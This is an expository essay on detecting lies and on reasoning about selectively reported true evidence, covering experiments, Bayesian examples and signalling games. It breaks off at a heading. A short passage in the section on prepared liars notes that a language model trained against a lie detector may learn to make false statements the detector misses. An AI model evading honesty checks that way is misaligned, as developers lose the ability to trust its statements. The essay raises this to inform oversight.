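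Experiments support the idea that outside information is more useful than the speaker's behaviour. Sánchez and colleagues describe eight experiments in which judges who saw only the speaker's behaviour were right 57% of the time, while those who also had background information were right 75% of the time. In another experiment, judges who saw only behaviour were right 51% of the time, and those who also knew what the speakers stood to gain were right 76% of the time. Seeing the speakers made these informed judges less accurate, since judges who had the same information but saw no behaviour were right 97% of the time.

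The students could only recall lies they had discovered, so their answers show how lies are discovered but not what proportion are. The students may also have misremembered. Sánchez and colleagues reduced the memory problem by having people, over ten weeks, fill in a survey whenever they thought they had detected a lie. Many of the discoveries were unexpected. People who were already suspicious looked at both behaviour and outside information, and found the outside information more useful.

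Not every study agrees with Levine. Sánchez and Masip (2020), in *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?*, asked 70 students how lies can be detected and then how they had detected lies themselves. The students mentioned outside evidence much more often in their second answers, as Levine would expect, but they still mentioned behaviour more often than outside evidence. Those describing one particular lie gave an average of about three behavioural clues and fewer than two of other kinds.

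A rival theory, the psychologist Chris Street's adaptive lie detector account, explains truth bias without assuming that people believe others by default. It proposes that people weigh whatever evidence they have about a statement. If that evidence tells them little, they rely on what they know about similar situations, where most people are usually honest. On this view, calling a statement true is a reasonable guess, and the same process could lead someone to guess "lie" where lying is common. *Lie–truth judgments* (Levine and Street, 2024) compares the two theories and concludes that they predict much of the same behaviour, despite proposing different mental processes.

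People do sometimes lean towards disbelief. Levine writes that he has never seen this in his own data, but Deeb, Evans and Vrij (2023), in *Contextualizing interviews to detect verbal cues to truths and deceit*, describe a study in which people leaned this way when judging non-native speakers. This fits Street's account more naturally than Levine's. Levine could reply that an unfamiliar way of speaking triggered suspicion, but he could say something similar about almost any case of disbelief, so such cases can test his theory only if it specifies the triggers in advance.

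Researchers also disagree about whether suspicion helps people detect lies. Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, report that people they made distrustful judged both lies and truths less accurately. Levine replies in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that the value of suspicion depends on how common and how harmful lies are in a given setting. He adds that asking people to judge honesty makes them think about lying, and he expects that people who aren't asked catch almost no lies as they hear them. If so, the 47% of lies caught in laboratory studies is far too high an estimate for ordinary conversation.

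### Judging by detail alone

If most signs of lying are useless, it might help to use the best one and ignore the rest. Verschuere and colleagues chose the amount of detail. Someone describing a real event can draw on memory, whereas a liar has to invent details, any of which might expose the lie.

In two of their nine studies, 338 people read alibis from students, half of whom had just acted out the theft of an exam. Readers who judged honesty in any way they liked could barely tell the groups apart, with a *d* of 0.06. Readers who rated only the amount of detail gave the honest alibis much higher ratings, with a *d* of 1.11. When the researchers averaged the detail ratings for each alibi and applied a cut-off taken from the other study, they classified 65% to 67% of the alibis correctly. When they did the same with the unguided honesty ratings, they classified 50% to 52% correctly. Averaging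 cancels out many individual mistakes, so these figures don't show how well a single reader would do.

Another of the studies tested the method in live interviews. Four interviewers spoke to 23 honest people and 21 liars and rated the detail of each account from 0 to 10, counting 6 or more as truthful. This rule correctly classified 91% of the honest people and 67% of the liars. A score below 6 therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 7.5, enough to raise the probability of a lie from 10% to about 45%. But only two honest people scored below 6, and if one more had, that probability would have been about 36%.

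The researchers also claimed that detail works better alone than alongside other signs. In their last study, people who used only detail were right 66% of the time, compared with 59% for people who also considered emotion, unexpected complications and admitted gaps in memory. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated the comparison with 549 people. Those who used only detail were right 67% of the time with an explicit cut-off and 62% without one, compared with 64% for those who used several signs.

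The replication gives only slight support to the idea that less information is better. Its results for the version with a cut-off were 1.23 times as probable if there was a real advantage than if there wasn't. But people in all three groups were right more than 60% of the time, and all of them considered detail. A listener who wants to use the method should decide in advance how much detail is enough, and needn't worry much if they notice other things too.

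All of this applies to people describing something they did or saw, who are willing and able to give details. The method can't help a buyer tell whether a seller's one-word answer about a gearbox is true. An honest person with a poor memory will also look like a liar. Levine says he has no visual memory and couldn't give a visually detailed account of an event he had witnessed. In addition, the experimenters told the liars to lie, and most of them had little at stake.

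### Comparing a statement with what you already know

Zheng, Rozenkrantz and Sharot (2024), in *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues*, studied evidence of lying that doesn't depend on the speaker's manner or style. In their card game, two players see the same seven cards, each red or blue. A computer picks a card at random for each player, who then reports its colour. A player who reports blue wins money from one who reports red, so anyone whose card is red has a reason to lie. The players never meet, and each sees only the other's report.

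A report deserves much more doubt when the mix of cards means that an honest player could rarely have made it. Suppose that half the people with a red card say it is blue. If only one of the seven cards is blue, 75% of the reports of blue are lies. If six are blue, only about 8% are.

Participants used this information. They caught 44% of the lies and wrongly suspected 20% of the honest reports. But they were also more suspicious in rounds where they had lied themselves, even though their own lies gave them no information about the other player. A statistical model fitted to the true answers gave no weight to whether the participant had lied, and it did better than the participants. The more people relied on how surprising a report was, the more accurately they told lies from truths.

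The table shows how often an accusation of lying would be correct in each of four sets of results, if one statement in ten were a lie. The tasks were very different, so the differences between these figures don't measure how skilled the judges were.

| Judges | Lies they called lies | Truths they called lies | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a lie after an accusation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided judges, Bond and DePaulo | 47% | 39% | 1.2 | 12% |
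| Judges of personal stories, Bogaard and colleagues | 38% | 41% | 0.94 | 9% |
| Card players, Zheng and colleagues | 44% | 20% | 2.2 | 20% |
| Interviewers rating detail, Verschuere and colleagues | 67% | 9% | 7.5 | 45% |

None of these accusations would make a lie more likely than not. That would take a likelihood ratio above 9.

A listener who has specific evidence can detect lies better by not revealing it too soon. Interviewers do this in the strategic use of evidence, a technique that Hartwig and colleagues tested with police in 2006. The interviewer finds out as much as possible beforehand, asks open questions that give the other person a chance to mention the relevant facts, and reveals the evidence only afterwards. An honest person has little reason to leave out those facts, while a liar who doesn't know what the interviewer has found may deny them.

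Suppose a car buyer has a garage record showing that the gearbox needed a major repair. If the buyer shows it to the seller first, honest and dishonest sellers will both admit to the repair, so the buyer learns nothing about their honesty. The buyer could instead ask, "What work has the car had done?" If 10% of honest sellers would forget to mention the repair and 80% of dishonest ones would hide it, leaving it out has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of dishonesty. These figures are invented, but they show that the record is more useful for testing honesty when the seller doesn't know about it. The buyer also learns about how the seller decides what to report, which helps in judging claims that no record covers.

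Other interview methods are designed to make lying harder, for instance with questions a liar won't have prepared for. Verschuere and colleagues cite an analysis in which this approach was 60% accurate, or 55% after allowing for journals' tendency to publish successes. Levine's advice is closer to the strategic use of evidence. He recommends investigating before the interview, ignoring the speaker's manner, checking whatever details can be checked, and revising the verdict as more facts come in.

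### What alerts people to fraud

In most experiments people know to look for lies, but targets of fraud usually don't. Junger and colleagues surveyed 2,864 people in the Netherlands and asked those who had been targets what had determined whether they were deceived. The sample included 958 near victims, who had faced an attempted fraud without falling for it.

Most of the near victims (69%) said they had recognised the fraud from what they already knew about such schemes. About 28% noticed mistakes, such as errors in a message, and 26% mentioned distrust. Only 8% looked for more information, for example by asking someone else or searching online. But among the actual victims who thought something could have prevented the fraud, a quarter said they should have looked for more information.

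People who relied on knowledge of fraud were less likely to have been victims, while those who mentioned any of the other strategies were more likely to have been. Someone who recognises a scam at once has no need to look anything up, so the people who do are probably facing more convincing scams. The result therefore doesn't mean that looking for information is harmful. The survey suggests that few people investigate a message unless they already find it suspicious, as truth-default theory predicts.

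Knowing about a common fraud is much like knowing the mix of cards in Zheng's game. Someone who has heard of criminals posing as a relative with a new phone number knows that such a message asking for money is often a lie, without having to detect anything in the wording.

### Automated detectors

The statistical model in the card game was a simple automated lie detector, and it beat the people playing. But the game suited it unusually well, because the model had the exact probability of each honest report and players had a reason to lie in only one direction. A program that judges ordinary statements has to learn signs of lying from examples, and those signs may not carry over to other kinds of lie.

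A sign of lying in one setting can be a sign of honesty in another. Markowitz and colleagues give an example in *Contextual considerations for deception production and detection in forensic interviews*. People who lie about their views on abortion use more negative emotional language than people who give their real views, but people who make fake emergency calls use less of it than genuine callers. A program that had learned from the abortion statements to treat negative language as a sign of lying would tend to mistake genuine calls for fake ones. Combining many signs doesn't remove the problem. Verschuere and colleagues warn that a method that weighs many signs can fit the quirks of the examples used to build it, and then be considerably less accurate on new ones.

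Machines can also measure things that a listener can't, such as heart rate or brain activity. *Lie Detection*, a review of the available methods, finds that physiological methods, neuroscientific methods and systematic analysis of a person's words all detect lies better than people watching for non-verbal signs. All of these methods still fall well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Even a very good detector would raise many false alarms if lies were rare. Suppose a program flags 95% of lies and 5% of truths, giving it a likelihood ratio of 19. If one statement in ten is a lie, a flagged statement has a 68% chance of being a lie. If one in a thousand is a lie, the chance is less than 2%. This matters more for machines than for people, because a machine can screen millions of messages, almost all of them honest.

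Language models raise a further difficulty because not all their false statements are lies. In *Automated Trust* (2026), Levine discusses students who used references that an AI system had made up. A system that produces a false reference without representing it as false isn't lying, so a detector that looks for signs of intended deception inside the system could miss the error. Judging the reference by its detail would fail too, since an invented reference can have an author, a journal and a year like any other. Looking it up in a library catalogue would expose it whether or not the system was lying.

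Training a detector to recognise a model's deliberate lies requires examples of such lies. The easiest way to get them is to tell the model to lie, which has the same weakness as telling students to lie in an experiment. The detector may learn to recognise when a model is following instructions to lie, and then miss a model that misleads people for some other reason. High accuracy on the kind of lies used in training is therefore weak evidence of how well the detector will do on other kinds.

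### What a prepared liar can do

Liars who know which signs a listener is looking for can often fake them. Eye contact is the easiest sign to fake, and some honest people look away. In *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic*, Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when liars hold the viewer's gaze and honest people avert theirs. People told to judge only by the amount of detail in a statement still did better than people who judged however they liked, but the misleading behaviour influenced them too, despite their instructions.

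Detail is only slightly harder to fake. Verschuere and colleagues expect liars to add details when more is at stake. Liars can also take details from a real experience and change only the part that matters. A seller could accurately describe a long drive through the mountains and leave out only the moment when the gearbox failed. Deeb and colleagues describe a study in which honest accounts contained more complications than entirely false ones, but not more than mostly true accounts with a lie embedded in them.

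Asking for details that someone could check makes lying harder. An invented garage invoice or a named witness makes the story more convincing, but may also expose the lie. This only works if the listener sometimes checks, because otherwise a liar can name a garage as freely as an honest person can.

A liar can stick to unsurprising lies when the listener compares claims with what is normal. In the card game, the liar would claim a blue card only when most of the cards were blue. These lies would be harder to spot, but the liar would have to give up lying in rounds where most of the cards were red. The listener's knowledge therefore limits what the liar can gain, even when it doesn't expose any particular lie.

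Fraudsters can also change their methods once people recognise them, so knowing about old schemes doesn't protect people from new ones. Junger and colleagues note that spelling mistakes used to help people spot fraudulent emails, but that these emails are now better written and more of the fraud takes place by phone or text message.

The strategic use of evidence depends on the liar not knowing what the listener has found. A careful liar can admit to anything that might be on record and lie only about the rest, or avoid giving a full answer until the listener reveals the evidence. A suspect who knows the technique will be especially wary of open questions. This caution can still help the listener, because the liar may admit to facts that the listener could never have proved.

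An automated detector is most vulnerable when the liar can use it too. The liar can try different wordings until one passes, even without knowing why it works. Similarly, if developers train a language model by penalising it whenever a detector flags its statements, the model may become more honest, or it may learn to make false statements that the detector misses. The developers can't tell which has happened from the detector's scores, so they need another way to check the statements.

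Most everyday lies come to light through other people or records that the liar doesn't control, so the evidence is hard to prepare for. A liar can reduce the danger by making claims that nobody else can contradict, such as claims about private conversations or intentions. The safest approach is to mislead without saying anything false. A seller who truthfully lists only a car's good points has no invented story to keep straight, and a buyer who checks each statement will find that it is true.

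## How should one update on true statements chosen to persuade?

Sometimes a source has to tell the truth, because a court would punish it for lying or the listener can check every statement. It can still choose which truths to mention. Each statement is real evidence, but a listener who ignores how the statements were chosen can be led to the conclusion the source wants.

### The clever arguer

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* (2007) describes an auction of two sealed boxes, A and B, only one of which contains a diamond. There are signs of which one it is, such as a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. A clever arguer offers to work for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B wins. The arguer writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then fills the space above it with signs that favour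 B and leaves out those that favour A.

The arguer's conclusion shows a listener only which owner paid more. The arguer would have written the opposite if the other owner had paid more, so the conclusion has a likelihood ratio of 1 unless the bids depended on what was in the boxes. Yudkowsky contrasts the arguer with a curious inquirer, who lists all the signs on both boxes before working out that box B has an 85% chance of containing the diamond. That figure is evidence because the inquirer would have written a different one if the signs had been different.

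It is less obvious what to do with the signs listed above the conclusion. A second essay, Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), supposes that the law forbids the arguer to say anything false and that the listener can't look at the boxes. If the arguer says box B has a blue stamp, it has one, and that favours B. But with enough signs to choose from, the arguer could make a listener who counts every such sign believe anything. A listener who ignores every statement avoids being misled this way, but throws away true information about the boxes.

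Yudkowsky argues that hearing a statement is different from the statement being true, so when a source says X, the listener should update on the fact that this source, following its reporting rule, said X. The calculation is the same as for the car sellers who might lie, except that a truthful source can say X only when X is true, so its reports always depend on the facts to some extent.

### Three game-show hosts

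The Monty Hall problem shows how much the reporting rule matters. A game show player must choose one of three doors, knowing that $100,000 is behind one and nothing is behind the others. The player picks door 1. The host then opens door 2, which is empty, and offers the player a switch to door 3. Yudkowsky considers three hosts who might have done this. The table adds the assumption that a host who could open either of two empty doors chooses between them at random.

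| What the host always does | Chance he opens door 2 if the money is behind door 1 | Chance he opens door 2 if the money is behind door 3 | Probability that the money is behind door 1 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens an empty door that the player didn't pick | 50% | 100% | 1/3 | Switch |
| Opens door 2, whatever is behind it | 100% | 100% | 1/2 | Either |
| Opens an empty door only if the player has picked the money | 50% | 0% | 1 | Stay |

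The player sees the same thing in all three cases. People who get the standard puzzle wrong usually update only on the fact that door 2 is empty, and conclude that the other two doors are equally likely to hide the prize. That would be correct for the second host, but the standard puzzle is about the first.

Grünwald and Halpern show in *Updating Probabilities* that a listener can update on X alone exactly when the source was equally likely to report X in every situation in which X is true. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random. Of the three hosts, only the second meets it, because he would have opened door 2 wherever the money was.

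The condition often fails. In one of Grünwald and Halpern's examples, two of three prisoners, *a*, *b* and *c*, will die, and *a* asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die. The jailer says *b*. Only *a* or *c* can now be the survivor, so *a* might think that his own risk has fallen from 2/3 to 1/2. But he would have reasoned the same way if the jailer had said *c*, so by this reasoning he could have lowered his estimate to 1/2 without asking.

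Prisoner *a* has overlooked that the jailer had to say *b* if *c* is the survivor, but could have said *b* or *c* if *a* is. If the jailer chooses at random when he has a choice, *a*'s risk is still 2/3. If the jailer avoids naming *c* whenever possible, the answer "*c*" means *b* is the survivor, so *a* will certainly die. Grünwald and Halpern prove that no reporting rule would make the shortcut correct for both of the jailer's answers.

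### Three heads out of ten

Yudkowsky's other example involves a coin that lands heads either 2/3 or 1/3 of the time, and the two biases are equally likely. Someone who never lies flips it ten times and reports that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips came up heads. How likely is it that the coin favours heads?

Davis (2019), in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, works out how to update on reports from two reporters. Each head is twice as likely if the coin favours heads as if it favours tails, so it has a likelihood ratio of 2, and each tail has a ratio of 1/2. An impartial reporter would have told you about the 4th, 6th and 9th flips however they landed, so three heads from this reporter have a combined ratio of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Starting from even odds, that gives odds of 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads, or a probability of 0.89.

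The second reporter says the same true words as the first, but this reporter's rule is to mention every head and no tails. You can therefore infer that the other seven flips were tails, so the ratio is 8 × 1/128 = 1/16, and the probability that the coin favours heads is 1/17, or about 0.06.

Often the listener doesn't know which kind of reporter is speaking. Suppose the speaker is equally likely to be the second reporter or someone who picks three of the ten flips at random and says how they landed. There are 120 ways to choose three flips from ten, so the random reporter has a 1 in 120 chance of choosing these three. The table gives the chance of hearing exactly this report in each case.

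| Reporter | Coin favours heads | Coin favours tails |
|---|---|---|
| Picks three flips at random | 1/120 × (2/3)³ = 24,691 in 10 million | 1/120 × (1/3)³ = 3,086 in 10 million |
| Names all the heads and only the heads | (2/3)³ × (1/3)⁷ = 1,355 in 10 million | (1/3)³ × (2/3)⁷ = 21,677 in 10 million |
| Total | 26,046 | 24,763 |

The reporters are equally likely, as are the coins, so the listener can compare the totals directly. The probability that the coin favours heads is 26,046 ÷ (26,046 + 24,763), or about 0.51, barely higher than the 0.5 it was before the three true reports of heads.

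This is higher than 0.47, the average of 0.89 and 0.06, because the report is also evidence about the reporter. It raises from 50% to 55% the probability that the flips were chosen at random. The answer also depends on how an impartial reporter would choose the flips. If that reporter had settled on the 4th, 6th and 9th flips in advance, they would have been certain to mention them, and the answer would be 0.88. Similarly, a car buyer can trust a garage's standard inspection form more than a seller's choice of the same items, because the form would have covered them whatever the inspector found.

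Davis points out that a listener who knows a truthful reporter's rule for choosing what to report can correct for it, but one who is wrong about the rule can be badly misled. If someone flips a coin with a 99% chance of heads 10,000 times, about 100 flips will be tails. A reporter you wrongly believe to be impartial could read out those 100 and convince you that the coin nearly always lands tails. This is why Davis says that "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind". He is mainly concerned with people who leave things out under social pressure, and who could at least tell others they are doing so.

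Real speakers' reporting rules are harder to learn than those of imaginary coin-flippers. The economist Robin Hanson, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, wrote that people really need to know which filters doctors, lawyers, parents and others typically apply. A listener could learn some of this by comparing what a profession has told people in the past with the facts that later emerged.

### What a one-sided case is worth

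An advocate for heads would probably name the heads one at a time and stop when none are left. If the order is random and the listener knows what the advocate is doing, the probability that the coin favours heads starts at 50% and rises to 59% after three heads are named, because a coin that favours tails might not have produced that many. After five, it is 81%. But if the advocate then stops, the listener learns that only five of the ten tosses were heads, and the probability falls back to 50%. If the advocate stopped after three, it would fall from 59% to 6%.

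Yudkowsky wrote, in reply to a comment, that the listener's probability rises as the clever arguer keeps talking, then falls sharply at the word "Therefore", because the arguer evidently has nothing more to add. The fall depends on the arguer having chosen to stop. Another commenter noted that if lightning strikes the arguer in mid-speech, the silence afterwards is no evidence about the boxes. The same commenter pointed out that people usually put their better arguments first, so a listener can count a series of poor opening arguments against their case without waiting for the end.

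One-sided argument can therefore be good evidence. If a claim is true, there are usually more facts that support it, so an advocate limited to facts can make a stronger case. The strength of the evidence depends on how that case compares with the one the same advocate would have made if the claim were false. If an advocate names every head, seven heads would make it 94% likely that the coin favours heads, while three would be strong evidence that it favours tails, even though each head alone is evidence that it favours heads.

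The phrase "damning with faint praise" describes something like this. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013), in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*, explain the effect as an inference from missing evidence. If a referee who knows James's work well says only that he is polite and punctual, the reader concludes that there was nothing better to say. The same words would not harm James if they came from someone who had met him only once, because the reader would not expect that person to know more.

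Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, put both cooperative and adversarial inference into one model. The listener imagines a speaker who gives every possible statement a score and tends to choose statements that score highly:

score = log P(the truth | statement) + β × log P(the speaker's preferred conclusion | statement)

Both probabilities are those of a listener who takes the statement literally. The first term rewards the speaker for being informative, as Grice's cooperative speaker would be, and β is the weight the speaker gives to persuasion. If β is zero, the model reduces to cooperative inference. If β is large and the preferred conclusion is true, a strong argument scores well on both terms, so the speaker has little reason to choose a weak one. If the preferred conclusion is false, the strongest arguments for it tend to be false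 too, and the first term rules them out. The speaker is left with weak arguments, so hearing one suggests that the conclusion is false.

Barnett and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a judge has to decide whether five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, average more than 5 inches. A contestant who wants the judge to say "longer" can see all five and reveals a 6-inch stick. Suppose all lengths are equally likely. If the contestant picked the stick at random, the other four should average 5 inches, so the best estimate for all five is 5.2. But if the contestant showed the longest one, the others are all under 6 inches and should average 3.5, so the estimate for all five falls to 4. In an experiment with this game, only the people who expected contestants to show their strongest evidence treated a weak stick as evidence against the contestant.

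The number of arguments the advocate had to choose from also matters. Gwern, in *Biased information as anti-information*, compares arguments to censored data, in which some values are known only to lie above or below a limit. If an advocate gives you the best arguments available, you know that the ones you didn't hear were weaker than the weakest one you heard.

A participant in a chat that Gwern reproduces worked out an example. The strengths of arguments for a claim follow a bell curve, with an average of 1.05 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false, and a standard deviation of 0.2 either way. An advocate has ten arguments and presents the best four, with strengths of 1.10, 1.09, 1.08 and 1.07. If these were a random sample, they would favour the claim by a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. But the six the advocate held back must all be weaker than 1.07. Each has a 54% chance of being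 that weak if the claim is true and a 73% chance if it is false, so together they have a likelihood ratio of about 0.17. Multiplying the two ratios gives 0.40, so a listener who gave the claim a 50% chance should lower that to 29%, even though all four arguments were above average.

If the advocate had only six arguments to choose from, the same four would have a ratio of 1.29, and the listener's credence should rise to 56%. An advocate who has searched longer usually has more arguments to choose from, and so needs a better case to persuade the listener to the same degree.

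Gwern offers this as a possible defence of the backfire effect, in which people who hear evidence against a belief become more sure of it. The effect, which psychologists usually treat as irrational, could be the right response to a poor argument from someone who should have had a better one. In practice, though, a study by Wood and Porter, which Gwern cites, tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,100 people and found no backfire on any issue. The model describes how a well-informed listener should treat an able advocate, but most corrections in the news don't come from someone presenting the best four arguments out of ten.

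The inference can also go wrong when the advocate is less able than the listener assumes. Gwern quotes a former Mormon who stayed in the church longer partly because the arguments against it were so bad. There may have been better arguments that those critics didn't know. Gwern suggests that half-hearted arguing may even be immoral, because it can leave the other person more confident in a false belief. That would happen only if the other person wrongly assumed that their opponent had made a proper effort.

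The listener must also know which side the advocate is on. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined an arguer, secretly paid by box B's owner, who argues for box A by saying it has turquoise elephants drawn on it. A listener who took this for the best possible case for A would favor B, as the arguer intended. Even an advocate whose side is known may change what they say once they know how the listener interprets silence, so the listener's and advocate's strategies have to be worked out together, using game theory.

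Selected evidence can be more informative than the same amount of random evidence. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares an examiner who asks a random question with one who lets the candidate pick the best answer from a larger batch. The second examiner knows the size of the batch and can allow for the higher score, so the answer's value as evidence depends on how much the score varies with luck. If luck follows a normal curve, extreme values are rare, and the best of several results varies less than a single random one. The standard deviation of the best of ten results is only about 59% of that of a single result, so the chosen answer is a better guide to ability.

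If luck follows an exponential distribution, where very high values are more common than in a normal one, the best of ten results has a standard deviation about 24% larger than a single result, so letting the candidate choose makes the test worse. Di Tillio and colleagues show that, if luck is normally distributed, an examiner could learn the candidate's ability exactly from the best of an unlimited number of answers. These results assume the examiner knows how many answers the candidate chose from. A car buyer rarely knows how many facts a seller chose from when listing the car's good points.

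Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to creationism. In his view, people can't fully trust the theory of natural selection until they have listened to creationists for five minutes and heard how weak the case against it is. A commenter objected that creationists' poor arguments don't confirm evolution, and that a theory should be judged by its own predictions. Most of the support for evolution does come from its predictions, but creationists have had a long time and a strong motive to find good arguments, so their failure is some additional evidence against creationism.

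### Can a listener follow the rule exactly?

To apply the rule, a listener has to consider everything the source might have said and how likely each statement would have been. This quickly becomes impractical. Grünwald and Halpern describe a computer that has to keep track of which of 100 people have a disease. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10³⁰, before the computer considers how its informants decide what to report. They also note that a listener often can't list the possible messages in advance, and realises only after hearing a message that it was possible.

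Abram Demski (2020), in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, argues that there is a deeper problem, which more computing power wouldn't solve. He gives a proof sketch that a listener who updates by Bayes' rule on a stream of statements from one speaker cannot meet four conditions at once:

- **Rich hypothesis space.** For any list of statements that a computer program could generate, the listener gives some probability to the speaker reading out that list.
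- **Belief in honesty.** The listener is certain that whatever the speaker says is true. The speaker can leave things out but can't say anything false.
- **Minimal consistency.** The listener's probabilities for a statement and its negation never add up to more than 1.
- **Computable beliefs.** A program could work out the listener's probability for any statement.

None of these looks too demanding. Minimal consistency is far weaker than the usual laws of probability and doesn't require the listener to see every logical consequence of a belief.

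The argument uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. A program can list all of its theorems by working through every possible proof. The listener has a rich hypothesis space, so they give some probability to the speaker reading out exactly this list. Suppose the speaker does so. Each new theorem fits this hypothesis and rules out others that predicted something else, so after enough theorems the listener's confidence in it will pass 50%. Say it reaches 60%.

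If the hypothesis is true, the speaker will eventually state every theorem. So for any theorem, even one whose proof is too long for anybody to read, the listener must think there is at least a 60% chance that the speaker will state it. Since the listener also believes that whatever the speaker says is true, they must give the theorem itself a probability of at least 60%. By minimal consistency, they must give its negation at most 40%.

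The listener's beliefs now separate all the theorems of arithmetic from all the statements that can be disproved from the axioms. If those beliefs were computable, a program could label any statement about whole numbers "likely" or "unlikely", and it would label every theorem "likely" and every negation of a theorem "unlikely".

No such program can exist. If it did, logicians could construct a statement S equivalent to "The program answers 'unlikely' when given S." If the program answers "unlikely", S is true, and following the program's steps gives a proof of S from the axioms, so the program should have answered "likely". If it answers "likely", following its steps gives a disproof of S, so it should have answered "unlikely". The program is wrong either way, so the listener's beliefs can't be computable.

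The argument doesn't require the listener to be certain that the speaker is honest. If the listener thinks that anything the speaker says is at least 90% likely to be true, then 60% confidence in the hypothesis still gives every theorem a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%, which is enough to separate theorems from their negations.

In a discussion of the result, another reader asked why the listener couldn't be mistaken about which statements are theorems. For example, the listener might expect the speaker to deny a theorem that the speaker hasn't reached yet. Demski replied that the conditions rule this out. The listener is 60% confident in a hypothesis about what the speaker will say, and this hypothesis already implies that the speaker will state the theorem. In Bayesian reasoning, a hypothesis's implications count immediately, even if the listener hasn't had time to work them out.

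The reader also doubted that the problem had much to do with honesty, and thought the real lesson was that you can't have a perfect model of the speaker. Demski answered that each condition is compatible with having a perfect model of the speaker among your hypotheses. In the example, a simple program can predict every line the speaker will say. The reader then rephrased the point, saying that to update properly on a statement you must know why the speaker made it, which in the worst case could require knowing everything the speaker will ever say. Demski accepted this version and conceded that the result would surprise people who study reasoning under limited computing power less than it would surprise an orthodox Bayesian.

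The result has little direct effect on ordinary listening, because it requires an endless stream of statements and a listener who considers every program as a possible model of the speaker. With ten coin flips and two possible reporters, anyone can compute the answer exactly. In harder cases, a listener can give up one of the result's conditions, most naturally by keeping predictions about what a person will say partly separate from beliefs about the world. People already do this, since nobody works out everything that their opinion of a speaker implies.

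In *The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news*, RationalDino (2023) offers a more practical case, which the blogger says Demski's post lacked. Two political camps each have many news sources of unknown reliability. If one camp persuades you, you will believe most of its sources and disbelieve most of the other camp's. So if you judge the sources one at a time, using each verdict to judge the next, you could end up on either side depending on which camp you heard first. In principle, applying Bayes' rule to the claims and the reliability of all the sources together removes this dependence on order, but nobody reading the news can track that many combinations.

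A listener can still apply the rule roughly. Using the condition from *Updating Probabilities*, they can ask whether the source would have been about as likely to make the statement in every case where it was true. If so, they can safely update on the fact alone. If not, they can at least consider the two or three most plausible reporting rules, as with the coin, and see how much the answers differ.

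### Using the rule as an excuse

People can misuse the idea of filtered evidence. Almost every argument comes from somebody who selected it, so they could dismiss any argument they dislike on that ground. Yudkowsky calls this a "Fully General Counterargument", meaning one that works equally well against true and false conclusions.

His answer is that people who are annoyed by an argument usually know the subject already and have taken a side. They have probably heard the strongest arguments for their own view, so the other side's silence about those arguments tells them nothing new and gives them no reason to suppose that there are further facts in their favour. The uncomfortable fact still counts against their view, just as a blue stamp on box B is still evidence for B.

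Suppose you have seen seven of the coin's ten flips, and they were five heads and two tails. That makes it 89% likely that the coin favours heads. An advocate for tails, who always reports every tail you haven't seen, now truthfully tells you that the other three flips were all tails. You now know the result of every flip, so the advocate's reason for reporting them doesn't matter. There were five heads and five tails, so you should fall to 50%. If you dismissed the report because it came from an advocate for tails, you would wrongly stay at 89%.

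A newcomer who had seen none of the flips should respond very differently if an advocate lists every tails and there are only three. The other seven flips must have been heads, so the coin is 94% likely to favour heads. Yudkowsky therefore limits his warning to people who are hearing about a subject for the first time and from only one side. They have the most reason to ask what the speaker left out and to look for someone on the other side who would have mentioned it.

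His answer is weaker for people who only think they know the subject. They may have learned the best arguments for their own side from friends and newspapers that also left things out. If your seven flips came from an advocate for heads who had ten to choose from, you have as much reason to discount the five heads among them as you would an opponent's tails. Suspicion of filtering is a good reason to change your mind about a claim only if you also apply it to the sources you like.

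A source with an obvious motive may still say something that settles the matter. Yudkowsky observes that when a brilliant advocate says the sun is shining, the listener should still conclude that it is probably daytime.

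## When does a source with an agenda still reveal what it knows?

A listener who works out how a source with an agenda chooses what to say can correct for it, but the source may then choose differently. Economists therefore look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither the source nor the listener could do better by changing only its own. They call the source the sender and the listener the receiver. How much the sender reveals in equilibrium depends on how far its interests differ from the receiver's, and on whether it can lie, can withhold information but not lie, or can commit in advance to a reporting rule.

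### What an equilibrium requires

In an equilibrium, as *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) defines it, the sender picks the message that will get the response it likes best, and the receiver responds in the way that is best for it given its beliefs. Those beliefs must follow by Bayes' rule from the sender's actual reporting rule. This last condition is strong because it requires the receiver to know the reporting rule, which a car buyer usually has to guess.

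Suppose a car seller can offer to pay for any gearbox repair in the next year. In that time, 5% of sound gearboxes and 60% of faulty ones will need a £1,000 repair. The offer therefore costs the seller of a sound gearbox £50 on average, and the seller of a faulty one £600. If making the offer raises the price by £300, only sellers with sound gearboxes will make it. Buyers will correctly infer that those gearboxes are sound, and nobody has a reason to change what they do. Sobel calls this a separating equilibrium, because senders who know different things send different messages. In a pooling equilibrium they all send the same message, like the sellers who always say "fine", and the receiver learns nothing.

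A warranty is informative because it costs more for a seller who is hiding a fault, whereas any seller can just as easily say "the gearbox is fine."

### Cheap talk

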